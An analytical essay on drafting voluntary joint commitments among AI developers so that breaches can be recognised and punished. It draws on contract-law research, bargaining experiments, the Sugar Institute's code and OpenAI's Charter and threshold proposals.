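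Ambiguity does the most damage when it leads the firms that should punish a breach to disagree about whether one occurred. Suppose a customer keeps buying from a firm after an apparent breach. If the text is clear, other customers can infer that this one has given up on joint punishment. Otherwise, it may only have read the case differently, and the others might have to watch several boycotts fail before they knew which explanation was right. Hadfield and Weingast did not model this case, but they expect sharp limits on how much ambiguity a system of joint punishment can survive.

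### How much a shared reading can change

Consider a business customer deciding whether to drop a developer that may have broken its promise. If enough others leave too, the developer backs down and the customer gains 1. If the customer leaves alone, it pays to switch supplier and achieves nothing, which costs it 2. Let p be the chance that the others leave. The expected value of leaving is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

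which is positive only if p is above 2/3. A customer that puts the chance at 0.5 expects to lose 0.5 by leaving, so it stays. If a shared text raises its estimate to 0.8, it expects to gain 0.4 and leaves. The text hasn't changed how much it dislikes the breach or what switching costs.

A text can only do this if the others are willing to act. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they would leave over something they recognised as a breach. To raise p from 0.5 to 0.8, the text then has to raise the chance that they recognise the breach from about 56 to 89 per cent. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that they would leave over a recognised breach, p is 0.6 even when the text is perfectly clear, and the customer stays.

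The more customers who must leave together, the more confident each must be that the others will go. If our customer needs all four others to leave and they decide independently, each has to be about 90 per cent likely to go. If any three of the four would be enough, each has to be about 71 per cent likely. In practice, their choices would not be independent after a public decision that a breach has occurred. All four would be reacting to the same announcement, so they would be more likely to leave together than if each had interpreted the text alone.

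### Contracts that firms consult but do not expect to enforce

Some firms seem to use documents in this way. For *Scaffolding* (2016), Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed 30 businesses in California about how they managed an important outside relationship. They recruited some by cold-calling and others through personal contacts, and nearly all the interviewees were senior executives. Eighteen firms, ranging from an advertising agency with ten employees to an equipment provider with 75,000, considered themselves innovative. They described relationships that mattered to their innovation, such as developing a product with another company. The other 12 were small firms, including makers of sweets, shoes and plastic bags, and described important customers or suppliers.

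These 12 firms gave much the same answers as Macaulay's manufacturers had half a century earlier. A clothing manufacturer's order forms ruled out cancellation, but it let customers cancel if production had barely begun. Each trade had its own customs for dealing with mistakes. A customer that ordered the wrong shopping bags had to accept them, whereas a clothing manufacturer bore the loss from a customer's mistake if it had not double-checked the order.

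The innovative firms avoided courts as well. They told Hadfield and Bozovic that lawsuits were slow and expensive, that damages were hard to prove and that suing would harm their reputation. Like the other firms, they relied on the threat of ending the relationship and on word of mouth in their industry. But they also paid lawyers to write detailed contracts, which they consulted often and amended as the work changed. A consumer electronics executive who cited contracts "all the time" had never expected to end up in court. Another interviewee agreed with lawyers that memoranda of understanding were unenforceable, but used them anyway because "it's all about clarity".

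Hadfield and Bozovic think these firms needed contracts because they had no settled customs to rely on. Nobody knew in advance what the work would involve, so the contracts could not cover everything, and the parties used phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith". Using contracts gave them access to contract law's methods for deciding, once the facts were known, whether someone had broken such a promise. Two lawyers with the same training will consult the same sources in the same order, so each can predict roughly what the other will conclude. For instance, specialists in American sales law know that goods "identified" to a contract has a technical meaning, which affects the damages a seller can claim when it resells the goods. A lay reader might think it means goods that someone can recognise.

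Experts other than lawyers could in principle do this job, but their knowledge tends not to cover new situations. A trade association may be sure that customers can cancel an order before the fabric is cut, but have no view on whether they can cancel afterwards. Engineers may agree on how thick a piece of steel should be but not on how many defective pieces in a batch are too many. Lawyers have a rule even for cases with too little evidence, which is that the complaint fails and the conduct does not count as a breach.

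The interviews only partly support this account. One interviewee described a contract that barred a firm from using its partner's technology to improve its own. When the researchers asked how the firms settled questions such as whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement, the interviewee admitted that they really didn't. Hadfield and Bozovic also did not collect the firms' contracts or test the idea that contracts help firms classify conduct, which is their interpretation of the interviews. The courts also mattered somewhat to these firms. An executive at the equipment provider said it helped to have litigation as a possibility, and some firms might have sued over a problem that threatened their survival.

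### When nobody has the job of interpreting the text

A joint statement of values usually lacks the support that those contracts had. If developers promise "responsible" release or "appropriate" testing, lawyers have no decided cases to consult on what the words mean. Two lawyers could easily disagree about the developer that retrained its model, and neither would have much basis for predicting the other's view. When footage of an armed Unitree robot appeared, nobody had the job of deciding whether the company had broken its promise.

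The unenforceable memoranda are the best evidence that a text can still help firms agree on what counts as a breach. But the companies that signed them had negotiated the terms and could telephone each other afterwards. The customers and employees who might punish an AI developer did not help draft its promises. A statement that no one is appointed to interpret is therefore more likely to create a shared understanding among its signatories than among outsiders, and rival firms depend mostly on outsiders to punish a breach.

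Signatories could appoint a panel to hear complaints and publish its decisions with reasons, which over time would give vague words a more definite meaning. Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that such a panel could be useful even without the power to impose fines. Signatories could also borrow terms from a technical standard or statute that specialists already know how to interpret. Both measures would complement better wording in the statement itself.

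A panel would need its own rule for weak evidence. If it followed contract law and made the complainant prove the breach, a secretive developer would win most cases. If it required the developer to show that it had done the tests, secrecy would count against the developer. The panel would also need some independence, because customers would have little reason to trust its decisions if the signatories could dismiss its members over a decision they disliked. An independent panel makes a promise more credible by taking away the firm's freedom to decide what the promise meant, which may be why firms often prefer a statement with no interpreter.

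### Binding the procedure but not the promise

In *Braiding*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010) studied a different response to vague promises, in which firms combine legally binding terms with informal ones. Courts can enforce a promise only if someone can prove what happened. Informal sanctions can work without proof, but the partners still have to see and understand each other's conduct. Two firms trying to invent something may be unable to prove what happened or to understand what the other is doing. A firm that mistakes an innocent error for a breach and punishes it invites retaliation, which it may punish in turn. Studies of repeated games show that letting some apparent breaches pass helps when mistakes are fairly common. Gilson and colleagues argue that in very unfamiliar work, there are too many mistakes for forgiveness to save the relationship.

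Their main example is a 1997 agreement between Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, and the large pharmaceutical company Bristol-Myers Squibb. The companies agreed to search for promising compounds together for three years. They could not specify what they would find, so the agreement instead set out in detail how they would work:

- A committee with three members from each company met every quarter to approve research plans and measure progress.
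- The companies exchanged quarterly reports, disclosed all inventions and opened their laboratories and data to each other.
- The committee had to decide unanimously. If it could not, the question went to senior vice presidents and then to the two chief executives.
- Bristol-Myers Squibb could stop funding the work if the chief executives failed to agree, but it then had to pay a termination fee.

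In agreements like this, courts penalise only blatant and provable cheating, such as secretly giving a partner's information to a competitor. They don't judge whether either company tried hard enough. Instead, each company learns how capable and cooperative the other is from the information they exchange. *Contracting for Innovation*, an earlier article by the same three scholars, adds that this knowledge also gives both companies a reason to behave well, because each would have to rebuild it with a new partner.

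Gilson and colleagues want the legal penalties to be light because penalties can make people cooperate less. When day-care centres in one experiment began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. They seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra care rather than as a penalty for letting others down. In laboratory versions of a business deal, people offered less and worked less hard once a third party could impose a monetary penalty for non-performance. Heavy penalties can also discourage honesty. Under ordinary contract law, a firm that asks to change the terms may give its partner grounds to declare it in breach, so it keeps its difficulties to itself. A developer that is struggling to finish its safety tests ought to be able to tell the other developers early.

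Hadfield and Bozovic think a contract can be useful even if nobody would ever enforce it, but Gilson and colleagues think the parties need at least a little enforcement to protect the exchange of information. If Gilson and colleagues are right, a purely non-binding statement between developers lacks much of what makes a contract useful. The developers could add some enforcement through a separate contract that required each of them to report certain facts about its testing every quarter and to refer disputes to their chief executives, while the promise to test remained unenforceable.

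Rivals would get less out of such a contract than Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb did. Those two companies had a joint project, and each would have lost something if the other had walked away. Competing developers may have no joint project, and learning a lot about each other's methods could make them more dangerous competitors instead of better partners.

### Networks that spread reputations also spread secrets

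The scope of the theory of braiding is also uncertain. Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, analysed a broad range of alliance agreements and found that many lacked braided mechanisms where the theory predicted them. Jennejohn argues that this is because partners face different combinations of problems besides cheating and design their contracts to address them.

A later article, Jennejohn's *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* (2020), is more favourable. It examines how the US government buys weapons. During the American Civil War, the Navy relied on personal relationships when it negotiated for the USS Monitor, a warship of highly novel design. By the end of the twentieth century, it could use "alpha contracting", in which the government and a chosen supplier write the specifications and the proposal together under a formal committee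 structure. The two sides often know each other well and expect more business, so they could rely on informal sanctions alone, but they still build the formal structure. Department of Defense studies found that the process increases trust.

Jennejohn (2022), in *Do Networks Govern Contracts?*, raises a more serious problem with relying on reputation to enforce promises. When firms have many partners in common, news of a breach spreads quickly, but so does valuable technical information. iBio, a small biotechnology company, spent ten years developing vaccines with the research organisation Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer also made agreements with other companies, and it eventually used technology from the joint work in a project with one of iBio's competitors. iBio sued in Delaware for breach of their written agreement rather than trying to shame Fraunhofer in public.

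Jennejohn found the same preference for formal law in more than fifteen years of research alliances between pharmaceutical companies, and in interviews with lawyers and managers. Companies used formal contracts more as they became better connected, the opposite of what one would expect if reputation were replacing law. Reputation may still have worked, because the contracts dealt with leaks, and a firm can rely on the law for those while relying on reputation for other things. But the firms in Hadfield and Bozovic's study often relied on reputation even to protect their secrets. The maker of a laser inspection system, for example, used confidentiality agreements it did not intend to enforce in court.

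Rival AI developers would risk leaks if they let others judge their conduct. To decide whether a developer has tested a model properly, someone may need to see its test results, the dates of its training runs and the weaknesses it found, all of which competitors would like to know. Developers have more reason to refuse than the drug companies had, because the drug companies shared information to make a product together, while developers would share it only to make a promise credible.

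They could reduce the risk by giving the evidence to an independent panel under a binding confidentiality contract and leaving the promise itself non-binding. But outsiders would then see less of the reasoning, and Hadfield and Weingast think outsiders need to follow the reasoning to punish a breach together. The panel could publish part of its reasoning. In the dispute about the retrained model, it could announce that the developer had changed the model after testing it, and that changes of this kind restart the three months, without disclosing the fault or how the developer fixed it.

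## Choosing between broad principles and specific rules

The promise to test every new model for three months is a rule, because it names a specific act for circumstances the drafters knew about. The panel had to extend the rule because nobody had thought about retraining. The developers could instead have promised not to release any model until they understood its dangers. That is a principle, a broad standard that can apply to circumstances nobody foresaw. It would have covered the retrained model without being extended, but two readers could easily disagree about whether the developer understood the dangers well enough.

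### Why a simple principle may beat a better one

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), Kreps asked how a firm could have a reputation for handling events nobody foresaw. In his trust game, everyone knows in advance what honouring the other player's trust would mean. But a firm has made no specific promise about an unforeseen event, so nobody can check whether it kept one. If the firm is known for a principle, employees and trading partners can instead check whether its response fits that principle. The principle works as a focal point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to. Kreps interpreted corporate culture as partly these principles and partly the way a firm communicates them.

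A firm that relies on a principle to support its reputation should choose one that others can check, even if a vaguer principle, applied honestly, would lead to better decisions. The firm may also have reason to follow its principle even when an exception would be sensible, because exceptions make it harder for others to know what the principle is.

Suppose that a developer gains 4 by breaking a promise and that public condemnation costs it 6. Outsiders sometimes miss a breach, and sometimes condemn a firm that has kept its word. Breaking the promise therefore only raises the developer's expected loss by

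6 × (chance of condemnation after a breach − chance of condemnation without one).

Under the principle "release a model only when its benefits outweigh its risks", outsiders might condemn half of all breaches and a fifth of innocent releases. Breaching then adds 6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.8 to the developer's expected loss, which is less than the developer gains from it. Under the cruder principle "release nothing that outside experts have not examined", the chances might be 0.9 and 0.05. The added loss is then 5.1, which is more than the gain, so the developer has a reason to follow this principle, though it will delay some harmless models.

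Kreps presented this account as incomplete because he thought economists still needed a framework for dealing with unforeseen events. It also does not establish whether people who agree on a principle cope better with surprises.

### An experiment with an unforeseen change

Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, tested this in a laboratory with 242 students. Each student played a buyer or a seller and kept the same anonymous partner throughout. In every round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 and the buyer chose a price from 0 to 100. Each unit of quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, and a quality of 10 cost the seller 40 points. That quality produced the largest joint gain, 60 points, which a price of 70 split equally. In any single round, however, the buyer could earn more by setting the price at 0, and so could the seller by setting the quality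 at 0.

The students knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how. Before the first round, each pair had 15 minutes to chat by computer and write a short, non-binding joint statement about how they would play the whole game, including the rounds after the change.

After the fifth round, the researchers described three ways the game might change. For each one, they asked the students what the agreement required of both partners, what they would do themselves and what they expected their partner to do. The students then played one of these scenarios for 12 more rounds, and in the first of those rounds they had to do what they had said they would. In this game, quality was worth twice as much to the buyer. At the old price of 70, the buyer would earn 130 and the seller still only 30. In some rounds the buyer could also earn 160 by buying elsewhere, which left the seller with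 the production cost and no payment.

Sixty pairs played this Baseline version. Of these, 59 agreed on a rule, meaning a quality and a price in numbers, and 18 of the 59 also agreed on a principle, meaning a general guideline that went beyond the numbers, such as sharing the gains equally. The experiment therefore compares a rule alone with a rule plus a principle, and provides no evidence about principles alone. The two groups earned similar amounts before the change. After it, the 18 pairs with a principle earned 1,752 points on average, 30 per cent more than the 1,348 points of the 41 pairs with only a rule.

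To find out why, Gibbons and colleagues built three measures from the answers about the three scenarios. The table shows how pairs with a principle differed from pairs with only a rule, and the effect of prompting another 61 pairs to think about principles. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Measure | What it means | Pairs with a principle, compared with rule only | Effect of the prompt |
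|---|---|---|---|
| Normative consensus | Both partners name the same price and quality as what the agreement requires | 34 per cent higher, but not statistically significant (p = 0.24) | Little change (p = 0.63) |
| Normative-behavioral consistency | Each partner does what he or she thinks the agreement requires | 92 per cent higher (p = 0.01) | Higher (p = 0.03) |
| Equilibration | The price is at least what the seller expects, and the quality at least what the buyer expects | Reached in 1.11 of the three scenarios on average, against 0.51 (p = 0.06) | Little change (p = 0.49) |

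The figures for consensus and equilibration count only cases in which the pair settled on the highest quality, which made up more than 90 per cent of the total. Baseline pairs that had both consensus and consistency in a scenario always reached equilibration there, and other pairs almost never did. Pairs that reached equilibration in more scenarios earned more in later rounds.

These results fit poorly with the argument that a text works by giving everyone the same view of what counts as a breach. Partners with a principle were not clearly better at agreeing on what they had promised, although 18 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate difference. But they were much more likely to act on their own reading of the promise. One possible reason is that a price of 70 looked obsolete once the game had changed, so partners with only that rule felt free to ignore it.

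The Baseline results cannot show that principles caused the higher earnings, since people who think of principles may be better at cooperating anyway. To test whether they did, the researchers showed the prompt to randomly chosen pairs. It reminded the students that they did not yet know the second part of the study, and suggested that they think about the principles on which they would generally like to act. The prompt raised the share of pairs that agreed on a principle to 85 per cent, from 30 per cent in the Baseline.

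Prompted sellers offered better quality in the three scenarios, by 0.92 points or 14 per cent (p = 0.08), and more often delivered what they thought the agreement required. But buyers were no more likely to pay what the sellers expected. In 39 prompted pairs, the seller started the new game at the highest quality, as the buyer expected. Quality over the 12 rounds averaged 9.4 in the pairs where the price also met the seller's expectation and 6.6 in the other 18, probably because sellers who felt underpaid delivered less. Prompted pairs earned hardly more after the change than Baseline pairs (p = 0.77).

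Gibbons and colleagues suggest that price caused more trouble than quality because the partners' interests conflicted over price. Both wanted their combined gain to be as large as possible, and it was easy to see which level of quality achieved this. The price divided that gain between them, and each could sincerely believe a different price was fair.

Gibbons and colleagues think the lack of a lasting gain more likely means that many of the prompted principles were poor than that principles don't improve performance at all. Prompted pairs were less likely than Baseline pairs with a principle to report that their agreement was clearly formulated. Among all pairs with a principle, those who reported differing interpretations earned much less (a correlation of −0.72). The students answered this question at the end, though, so those whose cooperation had collapsed may have been more inclined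 to remember a misunderstanding.

For developers drafting a joint statement, thorough testing is like quality in the experiment, since they may all agree that more of it would be good for the industry. Price is like the question of who bears the loss when caution hurts one developer more than the others, for instance because only one has a model ready for release. A statement that covers only testing could fail as the prompted agreements did.

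We can learn less from the experiment about outsiders, because only the two people who wrote each agreement could punish a breach. Also, only eight of the 18 Baseline pairs with a principle put it in their written statement. The other ten agreed on it in the chat, so a customer or journalist reading the statement would not have found it.

### Principles inside enforceable contracts

Some companies have written principles into their agreements. Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, describe contracts in which a customer and a supplier adopt six guiding principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other party's interests as comparable in importance to one's own. Equity means seeking a proportionate division of resources, rights and risks. The parties work out the contract together in a series of meetings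 and set up regular communication for the years that follow.

Frydlinger and Hart explain the benefit of principles with a model of grievance. Suppose that an unforeseen event costs a supplier 10 and that its customer could take over some of this cost. Without principles, each party considers only its own interests, so the customer thinks it should pay nothing and the supplier thinks the customer should pay all 10. The customer pays nothing, and the aggrieved supplier retaliates by withholding cooperation. If the retaliation costs the customer half of the gap between what the supplier feels entitled to and what it gets, the customer loses 5 and nobody gains. If principles lead the customer to think it should pay 2 and the supplier to think the customer should pay 8, the gap shrinks to 6 and the customer's loss to 3. The model assumes that adopting principles makes the parties care more about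 each other, so it is not evidence that they do.

The main case is a group of hospital doctors in British Columbia, the South Island Hospitalists, who worked for the Vancouver Island Health Authority. As family doctors stopped treating their patients in hospital, the group's workload rose sharply, but the authority did not pay for more hours. Some of the doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges. The two sides signed a contract with guiding principles in 2018. When the pandemic came, the number of patients fell by 60 per cent, and the contract had no term covering this. The doctors rearranged their schedules to reduce their paid hours, and all of them kept their jobs. Both sides reported a much better relationship, which one of the doctors credited to the principles.

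Another case shows a weakness of specific rules. The services company ISS managed buildings in the Netherlands for the consultancy Accenture, which paid it according to performance indicators. In interviews, people from both companies said ISS made sure it performed well in the periods when Accenture was measuring. Accenture tended to give low scores for work that met the contract's requirements but did not exceed them. The interviewees said this behavior stopped after the companies adopted guiding principles in 2017.

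These are a few successes, described mostly by the participants, and Frydlinger helped develop the method. Frydlinger and Hart warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample, and admit that they can't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of all the meetings.

The contracts are also legally enforceable, and include the principles alongside ordinary terms on price, liability and confidentiality. Frydlinger and Hart give several reasons for putting the principles in a formal contract. Such a contract has symbolic weight, and it still applies after the people who negotiated it have left. Few companies would want to risk an expensive court case over a principle, even one whose meaning is uncertain. But an opportunistic partner could threaten to sue over an ambiguous principle to extract a concession. Frydlinger and Hart don't regard informal charters as fundamentally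 different, and mention one that the Australian Navy used successfully with suppliers, though it accompanied a formal contract. In the model from an earlier version of their paper, principles and ordinary terms together lead to a better outcome than either alone.

The cases therefore can't show how well principles would work in a statement with no contract behind it. Competing developers would also need different principles, which would have to concern how they treat everyone else. A customer and its supplier can reasonably promise to look after each other's interests, but the public has little to gain from loyalty between rivals.

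### Values that everyone proclaims

The easiest principles to agree on are those that nobody would reject. In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) examined the values that large American companies advertise. They found that 85 per cent of companies in the S&P 500 share index had a section of their website about their culture. Innovation was the most common value, mentioned by 80 per cent, while 70 per cent mentioned integrity and respect. Guiso and colleagues found no significant correlation between these proclaimed values and the companies' short-term or long-term performance. They suggest this may be because values are easy to claim, so everybody claims them.

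What an audience learns from a claim depends on how much more often honest firms make it than dishonest ones do. Suppose that half of all firms are honest, and that 80 per cent of the honest firms and 60 per cent of the dishonest ones proclaim integrity. Overall, 70 per cent of firms then do so, as in the S&P 500. The chance that a firm proclaiming integrity is honest is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57 per cent,

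which is hardly better than the 50 per cent we started with. Now suppose that firms can promise to let outside inspectors publish whatever they find, and that 60 per cent of honest firms but only 10 per cent of dishonest ones are willing to do so. A firm that makes this promise is honest with a probability of 86 per cent.

Guiso and colleagues also used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms. According to Chicago Booth, they looked at how strongly employees agreed that management's actions match its words and that management is honest and ethical in its business practices. Firms whose employees agreed more strongly were more productive and profitable. These correlations don't prove that integrity caused the success, though they held after adjustments for the tendency of contented employees to praise everything. They suggest that integrity benefits a firm when its employees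 can see it, even if listing it as a value on a website does not.

A rule can still be useful if every firm signs it. The signatures would reveal little about who is honest, but people could later use the rule to identify breaches. A value such as "responsibility" serves neither purpose. Guiso and colleagues make a similar point about norms inside a firm. Coworkers can shun someone who is rude to customers, even though no court would punish the rudeness, but this works only if the norm is coarse enough for violations to be easy to detect.

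### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a safety-conscious rival that neared artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It explained that it was concerned that the late stages of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. Only OpenAI made this promise, so the Charter is not an inter-firm statement, but a joint text could easily contain the same words. The table covers, phrase by phrase, whether a rival could tell that OpenAI had broken the promise.

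| Phrase | Could a rival classify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | No | The Charter does not specify whose values count or who compares them |
| "safety-conscious" | Barely | A rival could point to its tests and published policies, but so could nearly every developer |
| "comes close to building AGI" | Partly | The Charter defines AGI, but being close to it is a matter of forecasting |
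| "before we do" | Rarely | A rival would have to know how far OpenAI's unreleased models had come |
| "stop competing" | Mostly | Anyone can see whether OpenAI is still selling rival products, though not whether it is still training models |
| "start assisting" | Partly | The other project would know whether it had received help, but not how much OpenAI owed it |

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could test much of this definition, for example by comparing a system with workers in many occupations. They would first have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and how much supervision a system can need and still count as highly autonomous.

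The most precise part of the clause is its "typical triggering condition", "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This sets a numerical threshold and a time limit, but outsiders cannot observe a probability. If the rival's forecasters put the chance at 60 per cent and OpenAI's put it at 40, the Charter contains no method for choosing between them. OpenAI also wrote only that this "might be" a typical condition, and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It could therefore reject any request to step aside without clearly breaking its word. Outsiders could observe whether OpenAI had stopped competing and started assisting, but those duties apply only once OpenAI, in effect, judges that the conditions have been met.

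By 2026 it was also unclear whether the promise was still in force. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat or withdraw the promise to stop and assist. In the nearest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. Yet the 2018 Charter has remained on its website, with the promise unchanged. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not explain the status of the promise to stop and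 assist.

The meaning of AGI has also shifted. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* describes how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a launch briefing in September 2026 by welcoming the "AGI era". Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought it had arrived. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. If OpenAI has already built AGI, no other project can do so "before we do", and the Charter's promise can never take effect. The Charter's definition would support a rival that disagreed, but no one has the authority to apply it.

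### A promise tied to a measured threshold

OpenAI proposed a different kind of commitment on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building systems above a given capability threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

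If a model gives the n pieces that really come next the probabilities p1, p2, ..., pn, its perplexity is

(p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(−1/n).

For instance, if a model gives two pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Developers could turn this into a rule that once a model's perplexity on an agreed set of texts falls below 4, its developer stops training it until independent testers confirm that the monitoring system catches 95 per cent of planted misbehaviour. The numbers are invented, but anyone with the test results could tell whether a developer had broken such a rule, without having to judge a rival's values or forecast when it will build AGI. Developers would also give up less than under the Charter, because they could resume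 training after a pause and their rivals would have to pause at the same point, whereas the Charter requires a company to stop competing. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards.

A rule based on a measured threshold works only as well as the measure it uses. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer could stop training just short of the threshold and then improve the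 model's reasoning to make it more capable. This would follow the rule but defeat its purpose, much as ISS did by performing well at the right times. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which would make this harder.

The developers could cover the remaining gaps by adding a principle that no signatory may use other methods to gain the capabilities the threshold is meant to control. The rule would settle ordinary cases and illustrate the principle, as the rules did for the more successful pairs in the experiment. An evasive developer could still argue about the principle, but the argument would be much narrower than one about "responsible" development.

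OpenAI's proposal also contains a vaguer principle. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...", and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. Every developer could make this commitment without changing its plans, because each would decide for itself whether humanity was still in control.

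### A checklist for wording

- Write a rule for each situation that the signatories can already describe, and state the principle behind it for situations they cannot.
- Choose principles that outsiders can check, even if a vaguer one would lead to better decisions when firms apply it honestly.
- Before signing, invent several changes in circumstances and have each signatory write down separately what the text would require. Redraft wherever the answers differ.
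- Include a change that hurts one signatory much more than the others, and agree on how to share the cost.
- Remove any value that a careless competitor would also proclaim, or tie it to an act that such a competitor would refuse.
- For every condition, name the measure, the people who apply it and the people who settle close cases.
- Replace words such as "typical" and "might" with a default that applies unless a signatory publishes its reasons for departing from it.
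- Put everything that matters in the published text, and when a new text replaces an old one, list the promises that no longer hold.

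## Making breaches visible

A rule requiring a developer to stop training at a measured threshold does little to restrain the developer if nobody else sees the measurement. In the earlier worked example, two developers had reason to keep their promise if a breach stayed hidden for two periods, but not if it stayed hidden for three. How long a real breach stays hidden depends on who can notice it.

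| Who notices | What they can see | Rough detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| The company, in its own reports | Everything, but it chooses what to publish | Months, or for ever if the news is bad |
| Outside evaluators | The models, records and staff that the company opens to them | Weeks to months, plus time for redaction |
| Staff | Daily decisions, including those nobody wrote down | Days, but outsiders may never hear |
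| Rivals | Release dates, products and published documents | Days for public acts, very long for internal ones |
| Victims and investigators of an accident | The failure, and sometimes the practices behind it | Unpredictable, and the harm has already happened |

Who can detect a breach depends partly on how the promise is worded. Rivals can see whether a developer released a model before an agreed date, but only staff or evaluators can tell whether it investigated every warning sign.

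### How sugar refiners exposed secret price cuts

Firms can spot a rival's breach much more easily if they have all agreed to do business in a way that makes breaches visible. American sugar refiners made such an agreement in the 1920s. Before that, they quoted an official price but secretly gave favoured customers a rebate or a free service, so a refiner that lost a customer often couldn't tell whether a rival had undercut it. The Supreme Court later noted that at least 30 per cent of the sugar they sold in 1927 had carried a secret concession.

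At the end of 1927 the refiners formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, with a written Code of Ethics. The code required them to sell only at prices and terms they had publicly announced, and to treat all customers alike. A refiner could still cut its price, but only openly and for everyone. The Institute never fixed prices, output or market shares, as Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*.

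Other rules removed ways of disguising a discount. The Institute opposed discounts for large orders, because a refiner could favour a small customer by billing it as a large one. It also objected to anyone working as both a broker and a merchant, because he could collect a broker's commission on sugar he was buying for himself, which amounted to a rebate. The refiners gave up these practices even when they were harmless, so that disguised discounts would be easier to see. Kreps similarly recommended choosing a principle that others can check.

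*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), by the same two economists, draws on detailed notes from the refiners' weekly meetings. There, the refiners interpreted the code, adapted it to new situations and decided whether somebody had cheated. A refiner planning something unusual could also explain it so that the others did not mistake it for cheating. The meetings therefore served the same purpose as the panel that could have ruled on the retrained model.

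Established theories of collusion predict that firms won't cheat if the threatened punishment is large enough. Some refiners cheated anyway, but the others retaliated only mildly and did not abandon the agreement. Genesove and Mullin attribute this restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. The Institute still raised prices, until the Supreme Court held several of its practices illegal in 1936. This suggests that an agreement can survive some cheating without drastic punishment, perhaps because a refiner caught within weeks had gained little.

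Breaches were easy to detect in the sugar industry because one refiner's product was almost the same as another's, and a breach was mainly a price that a customer knew and might mention. Even so, Genesove and Mullin note that a trade association like the Institute has less power to audit its members than a head office has to audit its own divisions. AI developers have no customers who could tell them how long a rival tested its model.

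AI developers could copy the refiners' method, though. For instance, each developer could announce when testing begins and give an evaluator a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator could later confirm that the released model was the one tested, without learning how it works. This would rule out some harmless last-minute fixes, but it would expose the kind of retraining that caused the earlier dispute.

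### Scoring companies on what they publish

Without rules like these, outsiders mostly have to judge companies by what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged companies this way on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from them, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

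Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

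The two scorers initially agreed in 75.6 per cent of cases. If they had awarded points at random, at the rate the companies eventually earned them, they would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues name the commitments' ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. If two researchers on the same project differ on about a quarter of cases, customers and journalists are unlikely to agree unaided.

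OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, with 13.3. The average was 53.3 per cent, and scores on several items were much lower.

| Item | Companies with sufficient public evidence |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 of 16 scored zero on all three indicators, and none scored full marks |
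| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Eight of 16 scored zero |
| Sharing information with government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Only Google and Inflection |
| Detecting threats from insiders | Only Anthropic |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | None |

The average score for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the study's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results. The scores reported for individual companies fit the lower figure. At the other extreme, companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them scored well only because they made no models that produce either.

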